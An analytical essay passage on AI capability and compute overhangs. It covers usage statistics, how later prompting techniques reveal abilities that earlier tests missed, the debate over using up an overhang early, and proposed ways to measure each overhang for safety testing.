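OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) tries to measure this with data from ChatGPT Plus subscribers. It counts reasoning tokens, the text a model writes while working towards an answer. A user at the 95th percentile used seven times as many as the median user, and almost three times as many per message. Heavy users therefore seem to have sent a little over twice as many messages and also asked harder questions. The average OpenAI employee used 15 times as many tokens as the typical subscriber. Among active business users, 19% had never used the data analysis tool and 14% had never used a reasoning model.

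These figures show that people differ greatly in how they use ChatGPT, but they don't measure a capability overhang. Someone who asks for a recipe and gets a good one uses few reasoning tokens, even though no ability that would have helped has gone unused. An hour of reasoning about a badly posed question uses many tokens and may give the user nothing. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that the measure is an imperfect proxy because it doesn't capture the limit of what the tools can do. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in heavier use.

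Outsiders disagreed more about who was to blame for the capability gap than companies did about whether it existed. The Decoder's *AI industry finds its 2026 narrative* described both OpenAI and Microsoft as arguing that users were the bottleneck. Fidji Simo, who led OpenAI's product business, gave product design more of the responsibility in *Closing the capability gap between frontier AI and everyday use in 2026*, writing that the leading AI company would be the one that turned research into products people found useful. In *How will OpenAI compete?*, the technology analyst Benedict Evans was more sceptical. Evans argued that if most users open ChatGPT only a couple of times a week and can't think of anything to do with it on an average day, it has not changed their lives, and that talk of a gap may be a way to avoid admitting that the product doesn't yet meet their needs.

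That objection applies to the value people get from a model but not to the safety concern, since a model that is useless to most of its customers could still help a few of them write malware.

### Gains that need no new training

The hardware overhang Jones describes takes time to use up. A company has to buy chips, build a data centre and train a model for weeks or months, and it can test the new model before anyone else has it. A capability overhang can shrink in an afternoon, because someone can find a better prompt and post it online for everyone with access to the model to use.

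GPT-3 is a real example of a capability overhang. About 20 months after OpenAI described the model, Google researchers introduced prompting with worked solutions, which raised its score on school word problems by 41 points. A careful tester in 2020 could have concluded that GPT-3 could hardly solve such problems.

A test for dangerous abilities could underestimate a model just as a test of school problems can. Suppose a developer will release a model only if it solves fewer than half of the tasks in a hacking test, and the model solves 20%. A new prompting method that adds 41 points would bring it to 61% without any change to its weights. The developer could then restrict the model if it runs only on the developer's own servers, but could not recall weights that people had already downloaded.

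Ordinary benchmarks make such mistakes more likely. In *gpt-4 prediction*, nostalgebraist complained that most research on GPT models used zero-shot and few-shot classification, a narrow approach that arguably missed the models' real potential. But a tester who expects a hidden ability behind every failure will often be wrong. The same post reports that GPT-3 could not understand Morse code, and neither could two of its successors, including ChatGPT, when nostalgebraist tried them.

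A company that uses up a compute overhang by training a much larger model may also create a new capability overhang, because a better prompt can help a large model far more than a small one, as the PaLM results on word problems showed. Tests that were good enough for the smaller model could then miss more of what the larger one can do.

Developers can remove part of a capability overhang by training later models to do by default what once needed a special prompt. Current reasoning models work through problems in steps without being asked, so the 2022 techniques should uncover much less in them than they did in GPT-3, though some other technique might still uncover a lot.

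### Using an overhang up early

Some people concerned about AI risk have concluded that developers should use up a compute overhang as soon as possible. Suppose that the largest training run anyone could afford is 1,000 times the largest so far, and that this limit doubles every year. If developers increase their runs fourfold each year, the ratio of the limit to the largest run halves annually, and they reach the limit after about ten years. After that, their runs can grow only as fast as the limit. If everyone instead stops for five years, the ratio rises to 32,000, and the first company to resume could in principle make a far larger jump. On this argument, steady growth now gives society smaller steps to adjust to than a pause would.

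Yudkowsky and Nate Soares describe a version of this argument about running AIs in *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In this version, if the smartest AIs always need a large share of the world's hardware, no single breakthrough can suddenly produce thousands of them. They call the argument "pretty bad" and the race it recommends suicidal, because researchers are too far from knowing how to align such systems. Small steps do not help much if the last one produces an AI that nobody can control.

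The example's numbers also depend on the doubtful assumption that companies would increase compute to the limit as soon as they could. After GPT-3, companies took about four years to increase compute a hundredfold, even though one paper had already shown that larger models worked. A pause might end differently, with several companies ready to spend, but a large gap does not lead to an immediate jump by itself.

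It also assumes that the limit rises at the same speed whatever developers do. Successful models attract money for more chips and data centres. Companies have since committed trillions, which is hard to imagine without ChatGPT. Rapid scaling can therefore raise the limit it is supposed to reach. *Superintelligence 27*, another set of notes on Bostrom's book, associates more hardware progress with a larger overhang and a faster intelligence explosion. A pause would presumably slow AI hardware growth too, though chips for games and phones would still improve.

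PulseAugur's *AI safety researchers debate hardware overhang risk from paused development* summarises an AI Impacts analysis that found no clear examples of a pause leading to a surge in other technologies. This counts somewhat against the fear of a surge, but history gives little guidance because few technologies have had a long pause while one of their main inputs kept getting rapidly cheaper.

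The case for acting early is stronger for capability overhangs than for hardware overhangs. Testers can look for an existing model's abilities without training a stronger one, and can do so before release, when the developer can still add safeguards. The main drawback is that good elicitation techniques also make models more useful, which brings in money to train larger ones. ChatGPT did this on a large scale and gave executives the evidence of commercial value that Jones had expected them to see in GPT-3.

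### How to measure each overhang

A compute overhang is a ratio:

compute overhang = largest training run someone could complete within a stated time / largest run so far

The numerator is uncertain. On Jones's figures, $1 billion buys about 275 times GPT-3's compute at $1,000 per petaflop/s-day and about 11,000 times at $25. A good estimate would start from budgets, the chips that manufacturers can deliver, and the electricity available to run them. It would also need a forecast of what the larger model could do, since a thousandfold increase in compute matters little if the scores barely improve. An estimate of how many copies existing hardware could run should use the speed at which people or other software need the answers.

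A capability overhang is a difference in performance on the same tasks with the same model:

capability overhang = best score under a stated amount of elicitation − average score that users get

The first term is the model's latent capability added to its default score. To find the second term, researchers could collect real tasks from a random sample of users and have those users attempt them with the model in their usual way. Skilled prompters would attempt the same tasks with the same model and the same limits on time and computing. Graders would then score the answers without knowing which group had produced them. The difference between the groups' scores would include the users' skill at judging and correcting answers, so the experiment would also need a group of skilled prompters who were not allowed to edit what the model wrote.

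For safety, the gap between release-day tests and later results matters more. A developer could keep an unchanged copy of each model and repeat the dangerous-capability tests every few months, using prompting and sampling methods discovered since. The rise in scores would show how much the first tests had missed. After doing this for several models, the developer could use the results to set a safety margin for the next one.
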